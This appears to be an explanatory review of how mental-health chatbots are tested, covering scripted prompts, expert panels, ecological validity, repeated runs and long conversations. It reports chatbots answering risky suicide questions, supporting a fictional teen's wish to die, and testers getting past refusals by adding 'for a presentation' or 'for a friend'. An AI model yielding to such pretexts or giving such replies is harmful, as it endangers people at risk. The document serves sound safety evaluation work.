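# Scripted Prompts, Real Conversations and Small Expert Samples in Chatbot Evaluation

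## How chatbots are tested with scripted prompts and expert panels

People increasingly ask chatbots for advice about their own mental health. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States reported doing so. To test how well chatbots handle such conversations, researchers often write the user's messages in advance, send them to one or more chatbots, and ask a small panel of professionals what they think of the replies. These tests are cheap, and every chatbot gets the same messages. However, the results may not hold for real conversations, which don't follow a script, and the opinions of a dozen or so experts may not represent those of their profession.

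### Why one message can get different replies

Almost every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The pick is usually a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, while above zero it sometimes picks a less likely one. Since every token affects the choice of the next, one unusual pick can change the rest of the reply.

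In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every repeat of a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text. Responses can vary even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the researcher Horace He asked a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds up numbers, which changes the rounding.

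A chatbot can answer the same message in several ways, and a test that sends each message once records only one of them. This hardly matters when the question is where a physicist was born, but it matters more when a user is at risk. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected replies from five models. In one prompt, a user reported suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. One reply gave phone numbers for crisis lines, while another declined to help with "requests related to self-harm" and only referred the user to an outside organisation.

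A prompt is the text that a user sends to the chatbot. A scripted prompt is one that the researchers wrote before the test and send unchanged, whatever the chatbot says. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. A run is one generation of a reply or of a whole conversation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and recommends several per task because outputs vary. The scenario is the invented situation behind the messages (doctors call it a vignette), and the transcript is the written record of one conversation.

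### From a single question to a real need

Chatbot tests differ mainly in how much freedom the user's side has to choose its words during the conversation, react to the chatbot's replies, and decide when to stop.

In the most restricted tests, researchers send a single question and grade the single reply. Cantor and colleagues took 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had already graded for risk, and sent each one 100 times to each of five models through the public website and another 100 times through the programming interface that software developers use. Because replies to the same question vary randomly, this repetition let them measure how often the models answered directly, which they did in 69.8% of the 30,000 replies. For the riskiest questions, the rate was 4.6% on the websites and 24.8% through the programming interface, so even a test this simple gives results that apply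 only to the way the model was accessed.

A fixed script combines several scripted prompts in one conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, wrote twelve scripts of five messages each. Eight moved from vague distress to acute suicidal danger, and four described severe distress without suicidal intent. Before the test, three experts set how urgent an adequate reply had to be at each step, and the researchers then froze the scripts. They also avoided lines that would make sense only as answers to a question from the chatbot. Any fixed script needs this precaution, because the next line is sent regardless of what the chatbot has just asked.

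A simulated user removes that constraint. A second language model plays the user and replies to what the tested chatbot says. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave such models ten invented user profiles, which differed in suicide risk and in how openly the user would talk about it. This produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, and three clinicians from a panel of six rated each conversation for safety.

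People can also play the user. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which researchers wrote to chatbots as fictional teenagers. One fictional girl wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the wish. In another test, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the user was an invented 13-year-old. When the chatbot refused a question, the testers replied that it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend", and in many cases the chatbot then answered. A person can improvise such replies, and those that work can later be scripted. *Beyond Simulations* later used "This is for a presentation" as a fixed second message, sent 100 times for each of 30 prompts.

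In the least scripted tests, participants bring their own problems to the chatbot. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* covers an experiment with 65 university students who had mild to moderate worries, such as anxiety about presentations. Each spent 30 minutes with a chatbot set up to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts, and the average session had 49 messages. The students' worries were real, but the researchers chose the place, the length and the chatbot. Only records of ordinary use, such as the 20,000 real conversations in *Beyond Simulations*, involve less control by researchers.

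Most published studies test chatbots under restricted conditions. Zuromski and colleagues reviewed research on how general-purpose chatbots and AI companions respond to suicide risk. Most of the studies used single questions written by researchers, fewer used fixed scripts, and none tracked what happened to real young users afterwards. The wider field is similar. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes 29 articles on the use of chatbots for mental health support. Of these, 18 tested chatbots on vignettes or standard question sets, and two studied patients in conversation with a chatbot.

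Researchers use scripted prompts mostly for practical reasons. Sending identical messages lets them compare replies across chatbots and between chatbots and humans, and a bad answer to a fictional person harms no one. The ethics board that looked at the work of Cantor and colleagues exempted it from review because it involved no human subjects, whereas the experiment with students had to exclude anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, the people it would be most useful to learn about. But Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, rated the vignette studies in their review as a high concern for representativeness because every case was simulated.

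### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed script with an expert panel and describes both in enough detail to follow. It examines how chatbots not designed for therapy respond to a person in difficulty, and how their replies differ from a therapist's.

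The team wrote two scenarios, each with five to six messages in the first person. In the family scenario, a user is caught between a partner and disapproving parents in a vaguely described cultural setting. In the crisis scenario, a user describes depression and social anxiety, and the conversation turns to suicidal thoughts. On 1 May 2024, the researchers tested both scenarios on seven chatbots. Three were general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), two were companions made for personal conversation (Replika and Pi), and two came from platforms where users create characters to talk to (Character.ai and Chai). All were current versions at the time but are old now; Cantor and colleagues were testing GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026.

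To recruit therapists, the team emailed 200 from online directories, asked around, and let the invitation circulate on mailing lists, so the number of people it reached is unknown. Seventeen licensed therapists took part, 13 of them women, with between 3 and 49 years of practice. They first answered the scripted messages from both scenarios as if texting with a real person, which took about 20 minutes. Each message appeared only after they had replied to the previous one, and everyone saw the same messages whatever they replied. They then read six transcripts, one from each of ChatGPT, Pi and Replika in each scenario, and commented aloud as they read, without knowing which chatbot was which. Finally, the team interviewed them about the role of chatbots in therapy.

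The researchers chose ChatGPT to represent the assistants, which had all behaved much alike, and chose Pi and Replika because each had a manner of its own. They left out the character platforms, where amateurs create the characters and behaviour is hard to standardise. The researchers report no repeat runs, so the panel judged each chatbot in a given scenario from one transcript.

Two members of the team then marked which techniques each therapist and chatbot reply used, working from a published checklist, the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions. They trained together until their agreement was high, though the article gives no figure for it. The averages per therapist and per chatbot were as follows.

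| Technique | Therapists | Chatbots | U | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 9 | .001 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 12.5 | .003 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23 | .02 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 | 22.5 | .02 |
| Affirming | 0.8 | 2.3 | 28 | .045 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 | 45.5 | .37 |
| Sympathising | 2.1 | 3.3 | 37.5 | .16 |
| Naming the user's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 55 | .78 |

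Therapists mostly asked questions, while chatbots mostly gave advice and wrote far more, averaging 1,415 words against the therapists' 393. The abstract lists self-disclosure among the things therapists did more often, but with a P value of .37, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The last two columns indicate that the tests compared 17 therapists with all seven chatbots in the methods section, although the abstract mentions three. U comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts the pairs in which one group's member has the higher value. P is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ. Seventeen therapists and three chatbots would form only 51 pairs, so the U of 55 in the bottom row would be impossible. With seven chatbots there are 119 pairs, and if the groups did not differ,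 U would be around 59.5, with a standard deviation of √(17 × 7 × 25 / 12), or 15.7. A U of 9 is 3.2 standard deviations below 59.5, which gives the printed P of .001. The panel's spoken comments, however, concern only three of the chatbots.

The therapists also ranked the three chatbots, giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third. In the family scenario, Pi received 40 points, Replika 35 and ChatGPT 27, but the differences were not statistically significant (P = .08). The order changed in the crisis scenario, where ChatGPT received 38 points, Pi 28 and Replika 24 (P = .03). These numbers are totals, although the article labels them as means. Each therapist gave out six points per scenario, so the 102 points in the family scenario correspond to 17 therapists and the 90 points in the crisis scenario to only 15.

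### From spoken remarks to themes

Besides counting the techniques the chatbots used, Scholich and colleagues studied what the therapists thought of the chatbots through thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in what people say. The analyst reads the session transcripts and attaches a short label, called a code, to each passage that seems important. A code may use the speaker's own words or describe the content. The analyst then groups related codes and develops the groups into themes, which are broader patterns relevant to the study's question.

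One therapist said of ChatGPT's advice to do something relaxing, "It's just so generic. I would never say that." A colleague complained that advice is "not a one size fits all". An analyst might code the first remark "generic" and group the second with it. In the published analysis, both appear under the subtheme "Generic advice", which belongs to the theme "Chatbot interventions" along with subthemes on the directive tone of the advice and on opinions that the chatbots put too strongly. The team did the sorting on a digital whiteboard, revised the groups in weekly meetings, and ended with seven themes and eleven subthemes.

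The therapists liked that the chatbots validated feelings and reflected them back, and one thought an opening by ChatGPT was close to what a colleague would say. The panel found the shorter messages from Pi and Replika more human than ChatGPT's textbook style, but disliked Pi's emojis. The main complaint was that the chatbots gave advice before asking enough questions. "There's so little that we know about the person", one therapist said of the family scenario. When chatbots mentioned "social anxiety" after two messages, half the therapists approved of the wording and half took it as a diagnosis. The remaining themes were the chatbots' failure to build a relationship or let clients find their own solutions, and broader issues with their use, such as transparency and the risk of dependence.

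The crisis scenario produced the most serious findings. Only three of the seven chatbots gave the user a specific phone number to call. Gemini named the US suicide hotline before the user had mentioned suicide, while Claude and the Character.ai chatbot each gave a number two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, the three chatbots whose transcripts the therapists read, gave none. The therapists also noted that the chatbots did not ask the basic risk assessment questions: whether the person has a plan, has the means, and intends to act. Therapists hold back advice until there is danger and then become blunt, but the chatbots were directive about family quarrels and tentative in response to suicidal thoughts. Pi, for example, wrote "please don't do that".

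Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations, especially in a crisis. They acknowledge that they examined only brief exchanges with scripted prompts, which "could influence ecological validity", meaning how well the results hold in a given setting of real use. They say that messages from a real user in real time might have been more naturalistic. They also call their sample of 17 therapists relatively small and say this could limit how far the results generalise. But they report reaching saturation, the point at which further data add little or nothing new, and infer that more therapists might not have led to significantly different insights. This leaves open how well replies to a fixed script predict what a chatbot does with people who write their own messages, and whether saturation, if the team reached it, shows that 17 therapists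 were enough.

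## What ecological validity means

The therapist study uses "ecological validity" in its common modern sense, meaning how well results hold in real use. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term in the 1940s, meant something narrower that he could express as a single number, and some of his followers have objected to the change. Part of their objection matters for chatbot tests. People who judge a test by its ecological validity often fail to separate the claim that the test looks like real use from the claim that its results predict what happens in real use.

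### Brunswik's cues

Brunswik studied how people perceive the world from indirect evidence. People can't see distance itself, for example, so they judge it from signs, which he called cues. One cue is height in the field of view, since distant things tend to appear higher. Cues are sometimes wrong. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the property it signals. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two don't go together.

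In one of his experiments, for example, participants lifted pairs of weights, one on each side. The weight on one side, say the left, was heavy two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so the side was a cue to the weight. Nine pairs would have six heavy weights on the left and three on the right. Since half of all 18 weights are heavy, the correlation between side and weight is the difference between the two rates, 6/9 − 3/9, or .33. It would be 1 if the left weight were always heavy and the right always light, and 0 if both sides were heavy equally often.

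Brunswik also measured cues outside the laboratory. People tend to see two close parallel lines as parts of one object. To test whether this habit is useful, he and a colleague took seven stills from a film, measured the gap between the lines in 892 neighbouring parallel pairs, and noted whether the two lines were the edges of one solid object. The correlation between closeness and belonging to the same object was only .12. The figure rose to .34 when they compared solid objects with the empty spaces between objects and left out shadows, ornaments and other special cases.

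The strength of a cue also depends on the surroundings. In magazine pictures, a point's height in the picture had a correlation of .61 with its real distance. In photographs of one person's daily routine, the correlation was .41, or .21 without the sky.

A chatbot depends on cues too. "I can't do this any more" may signal suicidal danger, but many people who write it are complaining about their job. If only the suicidal characters in a test write it, the phrase becomes a perfect cue. A chatbot that reacts to the phrase alone would do very well in the test and much worse with real users.

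### Sampling situations as well as people

An experimenter who invents the surroundings therefore also decides which cues work. Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to sample situations from ordinary life, much as pollsters sample people from a population. To show that it was possible, he had an assistant follow a student through her daily routine, stop her at intervals, and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The assistant then measured the object. The largest objects were about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and in the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about .99. An experiment with a few objects at fixed distances could not have shown that she judged size so well across an ordinary day. But the work took so long that Brunswik left open how practical the method was.

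Most of Brunswik's colleagues recruited many participants but gave little thought to the number of situations. He took his examples from research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. One study had 63 judges and photographs of 12 children, and another had 274 judges but also only 12 children. One psychologist even cited a crowd's failure to tell a railway president from a criminal, both seated on a stage, as proof that such judgements are worthless.

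Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, called this a double standard. In *Representative Design* (1998), he defends the rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled, and he applies it to situations as well as people. By this rule, the therapist study has a sample of 17 therapists and a sample of two scenarios, and recruiting more therapists would not increase the number of scenarios.

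Many psychologists replied that nobody can sample situations. Hammond expected recordings and computer displays to overcome that objection, and for chatbots they largely have, since companies can store conversations and some researchers have analysed thousands of them. A harder problem is that researchers must define the population of situations before they can sample from it. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) point out in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that Brunswik conceded he had never precisely defined this population for the student's day.

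The situations don't have to be real. Hammond also proposed building artificial cases that keep the statistical structure of real ones: the range of each cue, how often each value occurs, and which cues go together. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which Hammond and others asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways. The engineers saw ten features of each highway, such as lane width, presented as film strips, bar graphs or formulas. Most of the values came from official records. Someone writing chatbot scenarios could likewise base them on how long users' messages are in real conversations, how often users state their intentions outright, and which problems tend to occur together.

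### How the meaning changed

The newer sense spread in the 1970s. The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne had argued that participants in an experiment pick up hints about its purpose and how they should behave. Researchers therefore had to worry about the "ecological validity" of their experiments, as the International Society of Hypnosis recounts in *Martin T. Orne*, and could not assume that laboratory findings would hold outside. The psychologist Ulric Neisser similarly complained that memory research relied on lists of unrelated words and digits, which have few counterparts in daily life. The newer sense is still common. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology* (2026) counts ten studies, 14.1% of those it covers, that used "ecological" mainly to mean real-world relevance.

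Hammond objected that this usage applied Brunswik's term for the strength of a cue to a corrupted version of representative design. Brunswik had asked researchers to specify the conditions they wanted to generalise to and then sample them. But people who called an experiment ecologically valid merely argued that it resembled the "real world", which Hammond considered "an absurd concept".

More than twenty years later, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found that the confusion had grown. Psychologists had applied the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, data and even theories, and seldom said what they meant by it. They tended to judge a study by how natural and complex it was, but neither quality is easy to establish. In 1899, Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied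 that Mills had not named any concrete fault in them. Complexity depends on the observer. A participant may find a blurred striped test pattern stranger than a photograph of zebras, even though a vision scientist can describe the pattern with a short formula.

Holleman and colleagues would rather researchers named the context they study. In one experiment, pairs of people rarely looked at each other while baking a cake together, and the researchers discussed this as a finding about "real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues suggest calling it "cake-baking attention" and comparing it with attention in waiting rooms or at shared meals, to find out what these have in common. They think the term "ecological validity" would become unnecessary if everyone did this.

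Defenders of the modern use reply that the meanings of terms change as ideas develop. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes this argument but concedes that researchers use the phrase as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against the work of others. It recommends judging the setting, the stimuli and the responses separately. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, considers both senses legitimate because an experiment's validity depends on the validity of its cues. The example of "I can't do this any more" fits this argument, since the test misleads because the cue is stronger there than in real conversations.

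In 1977, Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, defined an experiment as ecologically valid to the extent that the participants' surroundings have the properties the researcher assumes they have. This definition doesn't require a real-world setting. An unfamiliar laboratory room suits a study of how children react to unfamiliar places but is a poor choice for a study of how they behave at home.

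The complaint that the term has changed meaning matters little in practice today, since few readers still expect Brunswik's meaning. The complaint that the term is vague is much stronger, and defenders of the modern use don't really dispute it.

### External, construct and face validity

Ecological validity is often confused with three other terms, the broadest of which is external validity. A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, tasks or conditions, whether or not these belong to everyday life. Cantor and colleagues found that models answered the riskiest questions about suicide far more often through the programming interface than on public websites, so a result from one form of access doesn't carry over to the other. This is a limit on external validity, even though no real user took part. Ecological validity is narrower and concerns whether a result holds in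 a particular setting of real use. Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, consider the difference so small that they doubt psychologists needed a second term.

An unlifelike experiment is not necessarily externally invalid, though some writers treat it that way. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which people saw fictitious Turkish words and made-up Chinese characters and guessed that the ones they had seen most often meant something good. The chapter calls this a good test of whether familiarity makes things attractive, but rates its external validity as poor because people never face such a task in ordinary life. That reason shows only that the task is unusual, and researchers would have to study familiarity in other settings to learn whether it has the same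 effect there.

Construct validity is how well a score measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Suppose a test measures "safety" by counting how often a chatbot gives the number of a crisis line. A chatbot that adds the number to every reply, even on unrelated topics, would get full marks without recognising anyone in danger. Running the same count on real conversations would not solve this problem.

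A test has face validity if people who look it over think it measures the right thing. If therapists read a crisis script and agree that it sounds like a client, the script has face validity for them. Their agreement is good evidence of how clients talk to therapists, but people may write quite differently to a chatbot.

### Looking like real use and predicting it

Clinicians who test memory and attention call the likeness between a test and daily life "verisimilitude". *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (2024), an overview of such tests for people with schizophrenia, notes that verisimilitude rests on judgement rather than data. The overview defines ecological validity as a predictive relationship between patients' test results and their behaviour in real-world settings, and only data can establish that relationship.

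Memory research shows that results can generalise even when the task is artificial. In 1897, Adolf Jost had people learn nonsense syllables. They recalled three times as much when he spread 24 repetitions over twelve days as when he packed them into three. Later researchers found the same advantage of spacing with spelling lists, statistics lectures, and postal workers learning to type postcodes. In other studies, people had to remember to make a phone call or send a postcard in their normal lives. These tasks were natural, but the researchers couldn't tell whether someone had used a reminder, or had remembered but chosen not to do it. Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that whether results generalise matters more than whether the materials look natural.

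Artificial tests often fail. During the Second World War, recruits in the United States had to line up rods at equal distances using an apparatus that hid nearly every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. Brunswik reports that the results had almost no correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane, where other cues are available. He thought that tests should use realistic cues, but he accepted that statistical evidence must override a test's resemblance to the task, even if the evidence favours a test that seems unrelated to it.

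The arithmetic used for the weights also applies to chatbots. Suppose that researchers send 20 chatbots a crude one-line question about an overdose, and ten of them fail. After release, eight of those ten give dangerous answers to real users, as do two of the ten that passed. The correlation between failing the test and giving dangerous answers after release is 8/10 − 2/10, or .6. The test therefore has considerable ecological validity for this outcome, even if no real user ever types that question. In Brunswik's terms, the test score is a cue, and the chatbot's behaviour after release is the property it signals.

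Even then, developers could train a chatbot to refuse that one line, which would improve its score without making it any safer. A correlation also helps to identify the more dangerous chatbots but doesn't show how often they fail in real conversations. A chatbot that fails the prompt 20% of the time might give a dangerous answer in 0.2% of real conversations.

Now suppose that the 20 chatbots go through a long conversation that a panel of therapists can't tell from a real one. Again ten fail, but this time five of the ten that failed and five of the ten that passed later give dangerous answers. The correlation is zero, so the conversation doesn't predict this outcome, even though it is lifelike. This could happen because the panel scored warmth, which may be unrelated to danger, or because the researchers ran each conversation only once, so that chance decided much of the score. Real tests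 can also predict poorly. In an Oxford experiment, chatbots that did well on medical scenarios by themselves were of little help to members of the public who consulted them about the same scenarios.

Realism matters even if the goal is prediction, because researchers can check a prediction only against records of real use, and there are none before a chatbot's release. Until then, a test's resemblance to real use is one of the few reasons to expect its results to carry over, and how good a reason it is depends on which features are alike. Hammond advised researchers to look for the variables that would critically change the result if they ignored them. For example, researchers can send the same messages with and without spelling mistakes. If the replies are equally safe, the test doesn't need to reproduce users' spelling mistakes.

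### Naming the real use

A claim about a chatbot test's ecological validity is incomplete unless it specifies the users, their tasks, the messages they send, the setting, and the outcome. In the therapist study, the users are two invented people, and their task is to get support from a chatbot not designed for therapy. Their messages are fixed lines from two scripts. The setting is a one-day test in which no one typing the messages needed help. The outcomes are counts of conversational techniques and therapists' opinions of some of the transcripts.

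How well the results hold for a real use depends on how closely that use matches this list. A person who opens a new chat, describes a quarrel with disapproving parents and reads the first reply matches it fairly well, although the models have changed since. A teenager who has talked to the same companion every night for months differs on nearly every item. The researchers' conclusion that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations covers both cases, but their evidence is much closer to the first.

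The outcome is easy to overlook because experts' opinions seem so relevant. Quartz (2026) makes a related point about a study in which 830 people rated replies to written scenarios from couple therapy. They gave ChatGPT higher marks than therapists for warmth and connection, but their own well-being did not depend on the replies. The 17 therapists knew far more about therapy than such raters do, but they too judged replies to an invented person. Their ratings therefore can't show whether anyone who received such replies would feel better, seek help or come to harm.

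## What a fixed script changes in a conversation

In a conversation, each person responds to what the other has just said. A fixed script sends the same next message whatever the chatbot replies, so a test can miss both good and bad behaviour. Other weaknesses come from how researchers usually run scripted tests, such as trying only one wording of a prompt and sending it only once, and these are easier to fix.

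### Facts that nobody has to ask for

Whoever writes the script decides what information the chatbot gets about the user, and when. In the crisis scenario of the therapist study, the user brings up suicidal thoughts at a set point in the conversation, so even a chatbot that would never have asked about suicide gets this information.

Real people often leave out important things. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices. Only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss, and what the others left out was often a worry about a possible diagnosis or something about their social circumstances. Clinicians therefore ask about such things instead of waiting for patients to mention them. For example, the body that accredits healthcare organisations in the United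 States requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 or older for suicidal thoughts. Getting people to talk is a large part of a clinician's work, but a script provides the information without the chatbot having to draw it out.

Standard question sets can leave out the cases in which asking the patient questions matters most. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on painful nerve damage caused by diabetes. They kept 60 of their 118 initial questions. They dropped, among others, questions that called for an individual dose or an emergency assessment of a particular case, because they couldn't turn these into a suitable standard prompt. They gave the chatbots no patient profile and allowed no follow-up questions. This design is reasonable for comparing general advice, but it excludes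 the cases in which a doctor would have had to ask the most questions.

A fixed script can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. A chatbot that asks poor questions looks better, because the script supplies the facts anyway. But a script can also leave out a fact that any real user would have given when asked. The chatbots in the therapist study had no way to find out more about the person, so the script may have caused some of their generic advice. Scripted tests also miss the way information can get lost between a real user and a chatbot, as it did in the Oxford experiment with medical scenarios.

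### Questions that get no answer

Suppose the third message of a script is "I don't see the point of any of it any more." One chatbot asks whether the user is thinking about suicide and, if so, whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out. Another recommends a walk and a regular bedtime. Both then receive the same fourth message, "My sister keeps telling me to get out more."

The first chatbot would probably have learned something from a real user's reply. If the user had a plan, it could have pressed them to call a crisis line at once. If they were only exhausted, it could have gone on to talk about the sister. With the script, it has to guess whether the user missed the question or is avoiding it. It may ask again, which looks clumsy in the transcript, or drop the subject, which looks careless. The scripted user doesn't get annoyed or leave after the second chatbot's poor reply,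 and the line about the sister even follows quite naturally from the advice to take a walk.

Raters can still give the first chatbot credit for asking, and they would if their checklist had an item on plans and means. But whether the question helps anyone depends on what the chatbot would have done with the answer, which the transcript never shows.

The therapists also got no answers to their questions when they responded to the scripted messages. They asked the user to elaborate about twice as often as the chatbots did, so the lack of answers could affect them more. It may have led them to ask more questions, since a therapist who gets no answer may well ask again. It may also have led them to make fewer suggestions, because many therapists would want an answer before they advise. The comparison shows how therapists begin to explore a problem, but not what they would do once the user answered.

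Careful writing reduces the problem. Peart and her colleagues wrote a script of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, that would draw predictable replies. They read 30 complete conversations and found them all coherent, with only mild slips, such as a user who wanted help planning a trip after the model had declined to help with it. But they concede that a model that asks about the user's wellbeing "receives an answer about the task". This mismatch disrupts a conversation about suicide more than one about pasta.

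In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared preset users with users who react to the chatbot. They had a language model play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots. In one version the patient followed a preset path regardless of the replies, and in the other it chose each message in response to the last reply. The chatbots overstepped a boundary about equally often in both versions, mostly by promising that everything would be fine, but they did so after an average of 4.64 turns with the reactive patient, compared with 9.21 with the preset one. However, the reactive patient was told to press on every weakness, which few real users would do. The experiment shows that a user's reactions can make a failure happen sooner, but the difference is probably smaller in ordinary conversations.

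### One wording and one run

A scripted message uses one wording to represent all the ways people might say the same thing, but chatbots can respond differently depending on the wording. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but to only 51.9% of implicit ones. Even one extra sentence can change the replies. In *Beyond Simulations*, written mostly by employees of a company that makes a mental health chatbot, adding "This is for a presentation" to prompts about eating disorders raised the share of harmful replies by GPT-5.1 from 58% to 83%. Adding it to prompts about self-harm lowered the share for GPT-5.2 from 29% to 23%.

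Both examples change what the user reveals or claims, but a neutral paraphrase, which changes only the words, can also affect a model's answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded a set of questions that test whether a model can work out if its developers are overseeing it. In the mildest version, a language model picked the best of three neutral paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and by about five percentage points on average, though it rose in some models. Rewording can therefore change which model scores higher. The questions weren't about health, so the effect on messages from people in distress could be larger or smaller.

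Real users sometimes write things that a researcher would be unlikely to think of. One user in *Beyond Simulations* explained a private code to the chatbot, using shapes and symbols for self-harm and colours for how urgent the thoughts were, and later wrote only in that code. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources, but a separate program that scanned the user's messages for risk did not flag them.

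Repeated runs address a different problem, which is that replies to the same prompt vary randomly. One question Cantor and colleagues repeated came from a user who felt they had "exhausted all options" and asked whether suicide may sometimes be justified. On the public websites, ChatGPT answered directly in 34 of 100 runs and Gemini in 52, so a single run would have been misleading whether or not it produced a direct answer.

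Rare failures are harder to find. Gemini's website answered one of the most dangerous questions in three of 100 runs, so a single run would have had a 97% chance of missing the failure. If a chatbot fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 3% and 100 runs, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even 100 good replies in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 2%, and one good reply rules out almost nothing. Gu and colleagues ran each of their 60 questions once per chatbot. Each chatbot gave between three and nine unsafe replies (5% to 15%), and the differences between chatbots were not statistically significant (P = .35).

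More runs don't make up for having only one wording. Suppose people have ten equally common ways to express a certain worry, and a chatbot always fails on one of them and never on the other nine. A researcher who picks one wording and sends it 100 times will probably find a failure rate of 0%, but could find 100%. Sending each of the ten wordings ten times takes the same number of messages and gives the right figure, 10%. Brunswik's argument for sampling situations applies to wordings too.

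### What builds up over a long conversation

The scripts in the therapist study have five or six messages each, while people who confide in a chatbot may exchange thousands over several weeks. Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots do worse when they receive information bit by bit.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of tasks, such as writing code and solving maths problems. They cut each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that some of his snowballs melt. The models' average score fell from 90% when they received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces, and scores fell even in conversations of two turns. The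 best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs widened greatly, which makes repeated runs even more important in long tests.

Laban and colleagues found that models guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation, since scores on split maths problems partly recovered when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that misreads the user early will then build on its own mistake.

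Liu, Chen and colleagues varied how they presented the messages in their twelve crisis and distress scripts. According to Peart and colleagues, the chatbots intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all five messages in one prompt, 50.0% when they received them as a conversation, and 41.7% when they received each message separately. But the single prompt also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements, which could explain part of its advantage.

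Peart and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. Three support workers from a community mental health service in London helped them write signs of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three strengths, for nine scenarios in total. Each scenario has five signs, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". None is meant to amount to a crisis alone, but together they should cause concern. The researchers added the signs to the same 21 everyday messages, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message, and ran each version 30 or 100 times per model. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario. The table gives the share of final replies that met their standard.

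| Model | All signs in the last message | Signs spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

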